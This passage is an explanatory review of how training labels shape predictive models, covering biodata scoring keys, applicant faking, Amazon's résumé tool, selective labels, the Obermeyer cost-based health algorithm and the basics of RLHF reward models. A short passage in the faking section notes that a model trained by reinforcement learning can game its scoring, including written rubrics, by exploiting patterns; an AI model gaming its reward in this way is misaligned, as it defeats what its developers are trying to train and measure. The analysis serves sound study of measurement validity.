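Earlier comparisons had produced conflicting results. In 1982 Mitchell and Klimoski found that empirical keys predicted better than rational scales, both in the original sample and in new people. Berkeley had found in 1953 that empirical keys predicted better at first, but that their validity shrank more in new samples. In two other comparisons, from 1977 and 1992, the methods had similar cross-validities (validity in new samples), and the researchers judged the rational scales easier to interpret. Hough and Paullin summarized 21 studies and found no typical difference between the methods, but they did not compare cross-validities, where an empirical key is most likely to do worse.

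In the largest summary, *Meta-Analysis of Biodata in Employment Settings*, Speer, Tenbrink and colleagues (2022) analyzed 180 samples and estimated a validity of 0.44 for outcome-based (empirical) keys that produce one overall score, compared with 0.24 for theory-based (rational) ones. Squaring these figures shows that the empirical scores account for more than three times as much of the variation in work outcomes.

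But the difference largely disappeared when the researchers compared scores with ratings of the matching part of performance, such as leadership scores with leadership ratings. Rational scales seem to predict the traits they were designed to measure about as well as empirical keys do. They fall behind when the outcome is broader than the definition, such as an overall performance rating. Either the definition leaves out part of good performance or the overall rating is influenced by things other than performance, and the validity figures are not enough to tell which.

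Many of these studies use supervisors' ratings, which are subject to the criterion problem, so there is a serious possibility of contamination, meaning that the ratings reflect things other than performance. Cucina, Caputo and colleagues (2013) found in *Scoring Biodata* that an empirical key predicted supervisors' ratings better than rational scoring did. The empirical key also did better than a compromise that set the points for each reply by how well it predicted a personality score. Only the empirical key was fitted to the ratings, so its lead could reflect real performance, supervisors' tastes or both.

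Favoritism cannot explain every such result. In the study of law enforcement officers, none of the keys predicted supervisors' ratings. The empirical keys did predict training academy grades and scores on a written work sample, with correlations mostly between 0.10 and 0.26, while the rational scales' correlations with both were close to zero. But this was not a fair test of theory, because psychologists had written the rational scales to predict misconduct, and the researchers had no usable misconduct data.

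The same researchers also tested 783 university students, using first-year grades as the outcome. A rational conscientiousness scale had a correlation of 0.20 with grades. Weighting the same questions by regression raised the correlation to 0.31 in students whose data had not been used to set the weights, but it made the score harder to interpret. The scale's internal consistency, meaning how well its questions agree with one another, fell from 0.91 to 0.25. The score now combined whatever in the answers went with good grades, so it was no longer a clean measure of conscientiousness. Cucina and colleagues accept this trade-off where prediction is the goal.

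### Using a key somewhere else

An employer usually wants to use a key on people unlike the ones who supplied the data. Empirical keys can remain valid in new organizations, contrary to what critics long assumed. Rothstein, Schmidt and colleagues (1990) found that empirical biodata keys for supervisors kept their validity across 79 organizations, as Cucina and colleagues note in their 2018 paper.

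In *Applying theory to the black box*, Siver, Speer and Christiansen (2019) proposed that whether a scoring key carries over to a new setting depends on how similar that setting is to the old one, which outcome the key was fitted to, and how well the questions cover the job. In two field studies, the keys' correlations with other measures changed as they expected when these conditions changed. Under their model, an employer can fit the key without defining the job, but still needs some theory of both jobs to judge whether the key will carry over.

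### Equal weights and learned weights

After choosing the questions, researchers have to decide how much each one counts. Dawes compared fitted weights with weights that a person sets, and argued that equal weights often do surprisingly well. The main reason is that when good predictors overlap, changing their weights hardly changes how people rank. For example, if two measures on the same scale have a correlation of 0.5, doubling the weight of one gives a score that still correlates 0.98 with the equally weighted score. Finding the ideal weights therefore improves the score little, and a small sample can easily produce bad ones.

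One of his examples used test scores, undergraduate grades and college selectivity to predict how professors would later rate graduate students. Equal weights gave a correlation of 0.48, while weights learned by regression gave 0.38 in new data. Learned weights did better in another example, which used eleven scores from a personality test to distinguish neurotic from psychotic patients. Across 861 patients, the correlation was 0.46 for regression weights and 0.34 for equal weights.

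Equal weighting still requires a theory, or some data, to decide which predictors to include and whether each one should raise or lower the predicted outcome. It does not protect against including a useless question, which would count as much as a good one.

Researchers disagree about how large a sample must be before learned weights become worthwhile. Reiter-Palmon and Connelly, citing Dawes, used a rule of five to ten people for each predictor. In many of the simulations in Beatty's *A critical review of empirical and rational strategies for item selection* (2013), regression weights on individual replies beat traditional keys once there were 1.5 to 2 people for each question. With larger samples, they explained more than twice as much of the variation as the keys did. The sample size needed probably depends on how much the questions overlap and how strongly they predict.

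More complicated scoring models have added less. *Comparing Empirically Keyed and Random Forest Scoring Models in Biodata Assessments* (Affourtit, Allen and colleagues, 2022) tested an empirical key against a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees and can pick up combinations of replies. In an organization that supplied 1,410 cases, validity was 0.382 with the key and 0.412 with the random forest. The gain was smaller in a second organization, whose data the researchers had not used for training. An improvement of 0.03 is small compared with the differences of 0.22 and 0.32 between expert-chosen and random questions in the student study. These figures come from different people and outcomes, but they suggest that an employer with a poor set of questions should improve the questions before buying a better algorithm.

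### Faking

Everything so far assumes that people answer honestly. The students in Reiter-Palmon and Connelly's study had no job at stake, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not examine faking. Faking matters for the comparison because questions chosen by theory tend to have an obvious purpose, which helps an expert defend them but also helps applicants cheat. For example, an applicant asked about finishing homework on time can guess which reply earns points.

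Real applicants seem to fake only some answers. Becker and Colquitt, in *Potential Versus Actual Faking of a Biodata Form* (1992), compared 231 job applicants with 58 current employees. People could fake about eight questions when told to, but applicants appeared to fake only three. Those three were more obviously relevant to the job than the rest and harder to verify. Kluger and Colella, in *Beyond the Mean Bias* (1993), warned 214 of 429 applicants for a nurse's assistant job against faking. The warning made average answers less extreme on questions with an obvious purpose but did not change the averages on questions whose purpose was unclear.

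Empirical keys can make faking harder because the most flattering reply may not earn the most points. *Faking Biodata Tests* (Kluger, Reilly and Russell, 1991) compared keys that score a whole question in one direction with keys that give each reply its own value. People pretending to be applicants could raise their scores on the first type of key but not on the second.

Later results are more mixed. Cucina and colleagues scored the personality answers of 162 students, half of whom were told to answer as if applying to a college they badly wanted to attend. On rational scales, those students scored better than the honest group by 0.53 to 0.69 standard deviations. When regression was used to weight each question, the difference fell to between 0.02 and 0.20. But a key that gave each possible reply its own value left a difference of 0.59 for conscientiousness, almost as large as the rational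 scale's. For that trait, the replies associated with good grades apparently also make a student look good.

The students in these experiments had to guess the scoring key and never learned their scores. An employer cannot count on applicants knowing so little for long, because they coach one another. A model in reinforcement learning can game its scoring much more easily than any applicant, because it receives a score after every attempt and can exploit patterns that nobody could have guessed. An obscure scoring key therefore protects a hiring test better than it protects a training target, though models also learn to game written rubrics, whose requirements are explicit.

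Checking the answers gives more lasting protection. Mael and Hirsch limited their questionnaire to past, observable events that someone could in principle verify, such as being on a varsity team. Their empirical keys added more to the academy's existing admissions measures than scales built to mimic a personality test did, and correlated less with a measure of how much people try to look good. The restriction also excluded some potentially useful questions, including most questions about what a person thinks or feels.

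## Hiring models trained on past decisions and ratings

The empirical keys in the biodata studies scored answers to questions that psychologists had written. A model trained on résumés can use any word an applicant writes. It learns from the company's own records how much weight to give each word, so faults in those records matter even more than they did in the biodata studies.

### Amazon's résumé tool

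In 2014 Amazon set up a team to automate its search for good applicants. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters article, describes the project, drawing on five people familiar with it. The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them on ten years of résumés sent to the company. The models recognized about 50,000 terms and gave each candidate one to five stars.

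By 2015 the company had realized that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to programming skills, which did little to distinguish applicants because most listed them. They gave higher ratings to résumés with verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

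The fact that most of the résumés came from men would not by itself produce a penalty for the word "women's". If Amazon had hired the same share of female and male applicants, the word would not have helped predict who got hired. The penalty suggests that whatever counted as success in the training data was rarer among women, or that the models gave higher scores to résumés that resembled a typical one. Dastin's article does not specify which outcome the models learned to predict.

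Amazon edited the models to make them neutral to the terms it had found. Dastin's sources said the models might still sort candidates in other discriminatory ways. If success in the records is correlated with being a man, any term correlated with being a man helps to predict success. When the team removes one such term, the fitting procedure puts more weight on others that carry the same information, and among 50,000 terms some will nearly always remain. The team could delete every term that differs between the sexes, but this would also remove much relevant experience, and the models would still be trained to predict the same flawed outcome.

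The models also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and the results were almost random. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. The project was an internal experiment that became public through the press, but some reviews describe it as a lawsuit. For example, *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning* (Campion, 2025) calls it an "early court case".

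### What a company can train on

In machine learning, a model's *label* is the outcome it learns to predict. Most companies have three kinds of records that could serve as labels for a hiring model: whom they hired, how supervisors rated those hires, and how the hires performed.

Hiring decisions are the most plentiful training data, because there is one for every applicant. A model fitted to them learns to predict what recruiters did. Campion describes how a recruiter may skim 100 applications and pick a handful to interview, so that the other 95 or so are recorded as rejections although nobody read them closely. Recruiters also often disagree about who is best, and their decisions depend on things unrelated to the applicant, such as how many jobs were open that month. The decisions contain no information about how well anyone did the job, so a model trained on them cannot distinguish a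 consistent mistake by recruiters from good judgment.

Supervisors' ratings concern the job, but they also reflect what supervisors like. In the earlier call-centre example, this made a test of likeability look better than a test of competence.

Sales, customer satisfaction and length of employment depend less on one person's opinion and more on circumstances. How long a warehouse worker stays, for example, depends on the pay, the commute and the manager. These measures are also narrow, since someone can stay for years and do the job badly.

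Ratings and performance records are also incomplete. They cover only the people the company hired, so nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done.

### Selective labels

Past decisions determine which cases have a known outcome, a problem researchers call *selective labels*. The problem is most serious when the people who made those decisions used information missing from the data.

Suppose 200 people, half of them with degrees, apply for 60 jobs. Recruiters hire 50 of the graduates more or less at random. They hire a non-graduate only after an impressive trial shift, and the company keeps no record of the trials.

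| | Applicants | Would do well if hired | Hired | Hired and did well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 100 | 60 (60%) | 50 | 30 (60%) |
| Non-graduates | 100 | 30 (30%) | 10 | 8 (80%) |

A model trained on the 60 hires would learn that non-graduates do better than graduates, although in the whole pool they are half as likely to do well. If the company replaced the trial shifts with the model and filled its next 60 jobs with non-graduates from a similar pool, about 18 of them would do well, compared with 38 of the 60 people the recruiters chose. Picking 60 of the 200 applicants at random would give about 27 who do well.

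The usual check is to test the model on hires whose data it has not seen. This guards against shrinkage but would miss the error, because the same recruiters chose those hires, so the non-graduates among them also do better. To find the error, the company would have to start recording the trial shifts, or hire some applicants its recruiters would normally reject and see how they do.

Hiring decisions provide a label for every applicant, but they measure the recruiters' judgment. Performance records are closer to what the company cares about, but they exist only for the people it hired.

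### What the models in favorable studies learned from

Hiring models look much better in published studies than in the Amazon case. Campion reviewed nearly 20 studies, the earliest from 2016. In those that compared the models' scores with job performance, the correlations were about 0.20 before statistical corrections and 0.40 after them, which he describes as comparable to tests of mental ability. The uncorrected figure is safer to rely on, because Sackett and colleagues' revision substantially lowered the corrected estimates for older methods. Campion also found that the models did not widen the gaps in pass rates between men and women or between racial groups, and may have narrowed them slightly. He adds that a model will reproduce any bias in its training data.

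Campion and the critics of hiring models disagree about what to assume when past data show a gap between groups. He argues that researchers should presume there is no bias until they have evidence of it, because the gap may reflect real differences in skill. But hiring records alone cannot provide that evidence, since a biased recruiter and an accurate one can leave the same pattern of acceptances and rejections. Researchers also need a separate measure of skill.

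Several of the most informative studies in the review had such a measure, because they did not train on ordinary company records. One is *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, by Liff, Mondragon and colleagues. Four of the five researchers worked at HireVue, which sells automated video interviews. The team first defined 15 competencies, such as adaptability and problem solving, and wrote 216 statements describing weak, middling and strong behavior. Thirty trained raters used these statements to score recorded answers from real applicants, with at least two raters for each answer. The models then learned to predict the average rating from a transcript, without using the applicant's face or tone of voice.

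The models' scores correlated 0.66 with the raters' scores. In five organizations, they also correlated 0.24 on average with measures of performance such as customer satisfaction and supervisors' ratings, although the training had used no performance records. The label in this study was a theory-first target, because the raters applied a written definition and the models learned to imitate the raters. Liff and colleagues point out that if the definition is wrong, the models will be wrong in the same way.

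Their results also have two weaknesses. Scores for different competencies had an average correlation of 0.58, so the models probably respond partly to how well someone answers questions in general. The models' scores differed very little between demographic groups, but the raters' own scores showed almost no difference either, and the researchers penalized such differences during training. We therefore can't tell from this study how a model would behave if its labels were biased and its training had no penalty.

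*Improving measurement and prediction in personnel selection* (Koenig, Tonidandel and colleagues, 2023) reports six studies. In four of them, models learned to reproduce experts' scores. In one of these four, people answered emails in a simulated manager's job, and assessors used lists of specific behaviors to score skills such as coaching and influencing. For 156 managers, the researchers also had supervisors' ratings of job performance. The assessors' scores for coaching and influence correlated 0.16 and 0.19 with those ratings. Scores from models trained to imitate the assessors had slightly higher correlations, averaging 0.26 and 0.23.

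A model trained to imitate assessors can outperform them because it applies the same rule every time, which removes some of their random error but not the errors they share. With 156 people, chance could also explain gaps of this size. The models may also have added a new error. Scores from the most accurate type of model correlated 0.74 with the length of the answer, compared with 0.50 for the assessors' scores. Koenig and colleagues think that longer answers dealt with more of the exercise. Even so, applicants who learned that longer answers tend to score higher could raise their scores by padding.

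The same study tested how much accuracy a model loses when theory limits the text it can use. One version of the model was given only sentences containing words linked in advance to the skill in question. Its scores agreed with the assessors' slightly less than those of a similar model that used the whole text (0.62 against 0.65), but they predicted job performance equally well.

Another of the six studies combined definitions with outcomes. Experts wrote a rubric for ten competencies that managers might show in written answers. The researchers cut the list to five, mainly by dropping competencies that applicants rarely mentioned or that the model was poor at scoring. The employer then chose two of the five, partly because they were the most strongly related to job performance. Only one study fitted its models directly to outcomes, predicting warehouse workers' productivity and turnover together.

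Much of the favorable evidence therefore comes from models that imitate careful ratings of defined competencies. It gives little reason to trust a model trained on ten years of hurried decisions about résumés. Campion advises companies with poor records to evaluate applicants more thoroughly for a while and train the model on those evaluations. He also suggests scoring words chosen in advance to reflect a skill, which requires no past data. He reports that in early research, the validity of these word lists was close to that of more complex models.

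### Three firms, three rankings

Models trained directly on outcomes can perform very well in the setting they were trained in. In *Learning about Markets from Models*, Alidaee, Khanna and Koning (2026) studied a hiring platform in Mexico and three of its large clients: a consumer goods firm hiring for warehouses and deliveries, a coffeehouse chain and a clothing retailer. Applicants to all three rated the same 42 statements about themselves, covering seven traits such as emotional control, collaboration and diligence. The models were trained to predict whether a worker stayed for more than 90 days.

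The researchers did not have the platform's own models, so they trained one for each firm, using records of 8,119 workers in total. Given one worker who stayed and one who left, a firm's model ranked the one who stayed higher about 86 to 91 percent of the time. When they tested each model on workers at the other two firms, the figure fell to between 47 and 51 percent, about the same as chance.

They then had all three models score the same 172,242 applications. If the firms wanted the same kind of worker, the rankings should have been similar. Instead, they were nearly unrelated and, if anything, slightly opposed, with pairwise correlations of −0.067, −0.078 and −0.106 (mean −0.084). On average, an applicant's highest predicted chance of staying at any of the three firms was 21.8 percentage points above the prediction for the firm where they had applied. About 15 points of that gap remained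 after the researchers adjusted for differences in the firms' overall retention rates.

Random error in the training data cannot explain the disagreement, which reflects real differences between the firms' records. Pairs of models trained on separate halves of one firm's data gave rankings that correlated between 0.38 and 0.45. When the researchers shuffled the workers among the three firms 500 times and retrained the models each time, the correlation averaged 0.255 and never fell as low as −0.084.

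They may differ because the jobs do. Calmness could matter more when dealing with customers than when loading a truck. But the clearest difference Alidaee and colleagues found was between the coffeehouse chain and the clothing retailer, which both serve the public. Among applicants with middling scores for emotional control, the change in retention associated with a higher score was 8 to 10 percentage points lower at the coffeehouse chain than at the clothing retailer. Perhaps calm people at the coffeehouse chain left for better jobs, in which case the difference in retention would be real but would not mean that they were worse at the work.

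Local habits could produce the same disagreement. Each firm had chosen its workers by its own methods before any model was trained, so its labels cover only the people it hired. In the example with graduates, a second firm might screen graduates with trial shifts and hire non-graduates at random. Its records would then favor graduates, and the two firms' models would rank graduates and non-graduates in opposite orders even if the jobs and applicants were identical. Habits after hiring also affect the labels, such as which managers dismiss people quickly and who gets the worst shifts.

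The models' accuracy is also somewhat suspect. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, it is equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.6 to 0.7, about three times what the studies in Campion's review found. But simple logistic regressions on the same answers did little better than chance, ranking the pairs correctly 53 to 58 percent of the time. In another simple model, adding the seven trait scores improved a measure of fit by 0.002, while adding the person's firm improved it by 0.052. The accuracy must come from complicated combinations of answers that have little to do with the traits as the platform defined them.

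Alidaee and colleagues take this as evidence that the relationship between answers and retention is complex and differs from firm to firm. Certain patterns of answers may also identify workers who joined together at one site and then stayed or left together. The researchers held out random applications rather than whole sites or later months, so their test cannot distinguish between these explanations. They acknowledge that they have not identified the source of the disagreement, and that only an experiment could show whether sending applicants to a different firm would help them stay.

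A firm could learn more by comparing models for the same job at two of its own sites. If those rankings also disagreed, different job demands could not be the reason. The firm could also do a job analysis to predict which traits should matter without using the retention records. Liff and colleagues used a job analysis in each of the five organizations to decide which competencies to score, then applied the same models everywhere without retraining them. Their models were much less accurate than the Mexican models were where those had been trained, but an employer could use them without any outcome records of its own.

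## A health-care algorithm that used cost to stand for need

Employers know little about the people they hire and almost nothing about how rejected applicants would have done. Hospitals and insurers hold far richer records, including diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and bills for nearly every patient, but someone still has to decide what a model should predict from them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used commercial algorithm whose developer had chosen badly. They could see the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the outcome it predicted and what later happened to the patients, which outside researchers rarely can.

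### What the algorithm was for

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programs, which give patients with complicated illnesses extra primary-care appointments and help from dedicated nurses. The programs are expensive, so health systems use software to choose who gets in. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year.

Ideally a hospital would pick the patients who would benefit most. Benefit is hard to estimate, so hospitals look for the patients with the greatest need, assuming they will benefit most. The algorithm's manufacturer then replaced need with something it could count, a patient's total medical spending in the coming year. The algorithm predicted this spending from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race.

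Spending was a reasonable target. Sicker patients usually cost more, insurers already record every bill, and the program was partly meant to save money. The rest of the industry used it too. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

### Right about cost and wrong about illness

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their risk was above the 97th percentile, and it asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

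The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. Black patients with a median score went on to cost $5,147 a year, compared with $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared the scores with later spending would have found little wrong with the algorithm.

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, and white patients had 3.8. Black patients' laboratory results and vital signs also indicated more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia at any given score.

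Both findings can be true because spending depends on getting care as well as on needing it. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues could not say how much each cause contributed, but possible causes include transport, time off work, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. As a measure of need, spending is contaminated because it also reflects access to care, and deficient because it omits untreated illness.

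To show how large the disparity was, the researchers simulated its removal. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The second figure comes from this simulation, not from a retrained model, though people often quote the increase as the effect of fixing the algorithm. The simulation used each patient's race and the illnesses the patient turned out to have, which a hospital could not know in advance.

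The doctors who made many of the enrollment decisions corrected little of this. Black patients were 19.2 percent of those enrolled. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9 percent.

### Three labels from the same records

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data. They used the same method each time, left race out, and changed only the label. One model predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up in the year. The table describes the patients each model scored in the top 3 percent of people whose data the researchers had not used for training.

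| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model trained on chronic conditions found about 40 percent more of those conditions than the total-cost model did, and its top group had nearly twice the share of Black patients. It also captured almost as much avoidable cost. Care management saves money mainly by preventing emergencies, and it raises spending on primary care. A hospital that wanted savings would therefore have lost very little by choosing the health label.

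The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The two teams kept the existing model's data and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758.

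That is a large improvement, but the new index should do well on this measure of bias, because the researchers counted chronic conditions and the index was partly a prediction of health. The result also doesn't establish that the newly selected patients benefit more from the program. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that people should judge such tools by what happens after the decision, because accurate predictions sometimes improve nothing. One of its examples is Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils will drop out, which an observational study suggested had weak or no effects on students.

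### What a definition added

The repaired model also learned from past records, so the repair was not a victory for theory over data. Nobody wrote down how diabetes or heart failure should affect the score. The developers only had to decide whether need means illness that the program could help manage or money that insurers will spend. That decision determined which column of the records to predict.

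They could not have made that decision from the records alone. Each model in the table does best on the outcome it was trained to predict. A developer who tested the total-cost model only on how well it predicted total cost would therefore have no reason to switch labels.

Training the model on more patients would not have helped either. Suppose that each chronic condition adds $2,000 a year to spending for people with good access to care and $1,600 for people with poor access, and that a program admits everyone whose predicted spending is at least $8,000 a year. Even if the predictions are perfect, the program will admit people with good access once they have four conditions, but people with poor access only once they have five. More data would make the estimates of the $2,000 and the $1,600 more precise, but people with poor access would still need one more condition to be admitted.

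Giving a model more information about each patient can make it worse at identifying those with the greatest health needs. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, tested this on a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer's team had released. They trained two models to predict future cost, one with 128 predictors describing current health and the other with 150 predictors, which added past spending, age, sex and race. At every program size, the smaller model identified more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases in the following year, and it enrolled more Black patients.

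Past spending probably helps to explain this result. Among equally ill patients, those with higher past bills tend to get care more easily. They will probably have higher bills next year too, so including past spending improves predictions of cost, but it may not help predict how ill they are. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, in models where an added feature has a linear effect, leaving it out gives better predictions of the true outcome whenever, among otherwise similar people, the feature rises with the recorded outcome and falls with the true one, or the reverse. If the recorded outcome differs from the true one only by independent random noise, the usual advice to include more information is sound.

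### Finding the mismatch before deployment

The easiest check needs no data. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) recommend a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, which Chouldechova and colleagues had proposed for child-welfare tools. Developers imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly and ask what would still worry them. The example with the $8,000 cutoff applies this test to cost. The test works there only if someone taking part knows that equally ill people can run up different bills.

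When records contain several plausible outcomes, developers can also train a model on one and check how well it predicts the others, which *Ground(less) Truth* calls outcome cross-validation. If the model predicts them all well, the outcome it was trained on may be a reasonable stand-in for what they share.

Cost might have passed that check. Obermeyer and colleagues thought that all three of their models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity evaluation. That seems right for an evaluation that pools all patients. The problem appears once someone compares illness between groups at the same score, so developers need to run the check separately for any group whose access to care might differ. This may not require many patients. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating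 Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that its method, AEquity, identified the least biased of the same three labels from a sample of 1,024 patients.

Psychologists gather discriminant evidence to check that a test does not measure something it shouldn't. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) turns that idea into a statistical test for models. The analyst names one or more acceptable outcomes and one that the model should not track, then rescales the model's score separately for each outcome so that it gives the probability of that outcome. For each person, she ranks the outcomes from best predicted to worst. The model passes if the forbidden outcome ranks worse than chance would explain. A failure is inconclusive, since the sample may be too small.

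Coston tried this on a model that used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether law students would have above-median grades in their first year. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed when the fourth outcome was gender, which was the worst predicted of the four for 45.7 percent of students, against the 25 percent expected by chance. It failed when the fourth outcome was race, which was the best predicted for 91 percent. Coston also trained a second version to hide race, and it failed as well.

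The 91 percent overstates the problem. In these data, 93 percent of students are white, so a model with no information about individual students could give each one a 93 percent chance of being white and nearly always be close, while its guesses about above-median grades would be no better than coin flips. Rescaling the scores does not remove this advantage, but comparing pairs of students does, because the result doesn't depend on how common each group is. When one student was white and the other was not, the model scored the white student higher 89 percent of the time. When only one of the two had above-median first-year grades, it scored that student higher only 63 percent of the time. So the worry about race is justified for the first model, but the ranking is weak evidence against the version trained to hide race.

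With race as the forbidden outcome, a test of this kind probably would not have caught the cost algorithm for the right reason. The average Black patient in the hospital's data scored at the 52nd percentile and the average white patient at the 50th, so the scores carried little information about race. But Black patients were sicker and should have scored higher. To find the fault, an analyst would have had to name the use of care as the forbidden outcome, which would mean she already suspected the label. The test also assumes that the acceptable outcomes are good measures. Coston makes this point about COMPAS, the criminal risk score, which could pass by predicting re-arrest well even if re-arrest is a poor measure of crime.

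### Why convenient labels win

None of these checks is technically difficult, yet developers often skip them. Fifteen interviews with data scientists, which Guerdan and colleagues published in 2025, suggest why. Besides validity, the data scientists wanted a label to be predictable, simple, cheap to obtain and easy to use at another site, and health-care cost does well on all of these criteria except validity.

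Predictability alone can decide whether a project goes ahead or which outcome it predicts. One interviewee would go ahead only if the model ranked pairs of cases correctly at least 70 percent of the time. Another, who wanted to predict complications of diabetes, started with heart disease but found it hard to predict and switched to kidney disease. Kidney disease was easier partly because it was so closely related to lab results already in the model that the inputs nearly contained it. The interviewee accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but would have been stricter about a tool for a clinic.

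Colleagues can also push for a simple label. One interviewee used a model that combined several outcomes to measure students' "engagement", but found that engineers and product managers distrusted it when it contradicted their hopes for a new feature. They accepted a single outcome they regarded as "hard data", although the interviewee thought the combined measure was more valid in some ways.

These people were aware of the problem. When the interviewers proposed length of hospital stay as a measure of how ill patients are, one data scientist immediately objected that crowding and staffing affect it too. Another abandoned a model for detecting celiac disease, despite its good accuracy, after realizing that doctors had tested only patients who already looked sick (a case of selective labels). A third wanted to measure reading ability but had proper test scores from only a few schools. The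 team predicted ability from pupils' work in an early online lesson, then checked the predictions against the scores it had.

Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common any of this is, and the most inventive examples came from very experienced people. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that teams set a minimum standard for each criterion before they start. Otherwise, teams tend to lower the standard for validity each time they find a more convenient label.

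### Diagnoses also depend on care

A defender of the cost label could reasonably reply that a count of chronic conditions also measures illness only indirectly, because a condition is counted only after a patient sees a doctor and the doctor records it. If access to care distorts spending, it will distort diagnoses too.

Medical records are an imperfect measure of who is ill. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) cites an estimate that 29 percent of uninsured Americans with diabetes are undiagnosed, compared with 16 percent of those with insurance. *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (2024) compared patients' reports of their conditions with their medical records and found that the rate of missing diagnoses differed between people with low and high access to care. *Ethical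 Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) notes that financial incentives can also change which diagnosis codes doctors enter.

Models trained on diagnoses learn the gaps in who gets diagnosed. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that predicted whether a doctor had ever diagnosed a patient with diabetes. Compared with a label that also counted positive blood tests, its scores underestimated risk in every group, and most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. This happened even though the model's inputs included each patient's race and ethnicity.

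The reply does not justify using cost as the label, however. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the true gap at the 97th percentile was wider than the recorded 4.8 conditions against 3.8, which strengthens the case against cost. Missed diagnoses would also weaken the case for the repair. The new label would retain some of the bias, and the figure of 7,758 excess conditions would understate it because that count excludes undiagnosed conditions.

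Developers can correct for missed diagnoses if they know roughly how many there are. The Bayesian study's model included estimated rates of missed diagnoses for insured and uninsured people, and it predicted diabetes better than ordinary regressions on the recorded diagnoses. The researchers had to take those rates from other sources because they could not estimate them from the diagnosis records. A hospital without such estimates could give blood tests to a random sample of its patients, including those who rarely see a doctor.

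## Reward models trained on human preferences

A hospital's records contain several outcomes that a model could predict, but a company training a chatbot starts with no record of how good each answer was. It has to create labels, usually by asking people to choose between two answers to the same prompt. Developers call training on these choices *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

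### From a choice to a score

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's choices between responses and fit a preference reward model to them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to raise the scores the reward model gives to the language model's responses.

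The reward model is usually a language model too, altered so that it outputs a single number, r, for each response. To fit it, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The left side is the probability that a person chooses response A over response B. It is 0.5 when the two scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's score rises further above B's.

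Suppose a user is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. Response A is sympathetic and suggests one quick practice run. Response B tells the user to practice and stop overthinking. The reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4, so the difference is 0.8 and the predicted probability that a person chooses A is 0.69. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the response the person chose. If the person chooses A, the loss is 0.37, and training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the person chooses B, the loss is 1.17, and training narrows the gap, with a gradient more than twice as large.

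The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. A score can therefore rank responses, but no particular value means "good enough". The formula also converts disagreement between people into a small difference in score. If 69 out of 100 people choose A over B, the best-fitting difference is 0.8, regardless of why the other 31 chose B.

In the last step, the language model writes a group of responses to each prompt and the reward model scores them. Training makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Most developers also add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If a response has become eight times as probable as at the start, the penalty is ln 8, or about 2.1, multiplied by a constant the developers choose. The average of this logarithm over the model's responses is the *KL divergence*,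 the standard measure of drift.

### What the choices measure

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, doubt that these labels are reliable and that they measure the intended construct, two things a psychologist would check. They point to decades of survey research in which people gave answers without holding any opinion, or made one up on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind.

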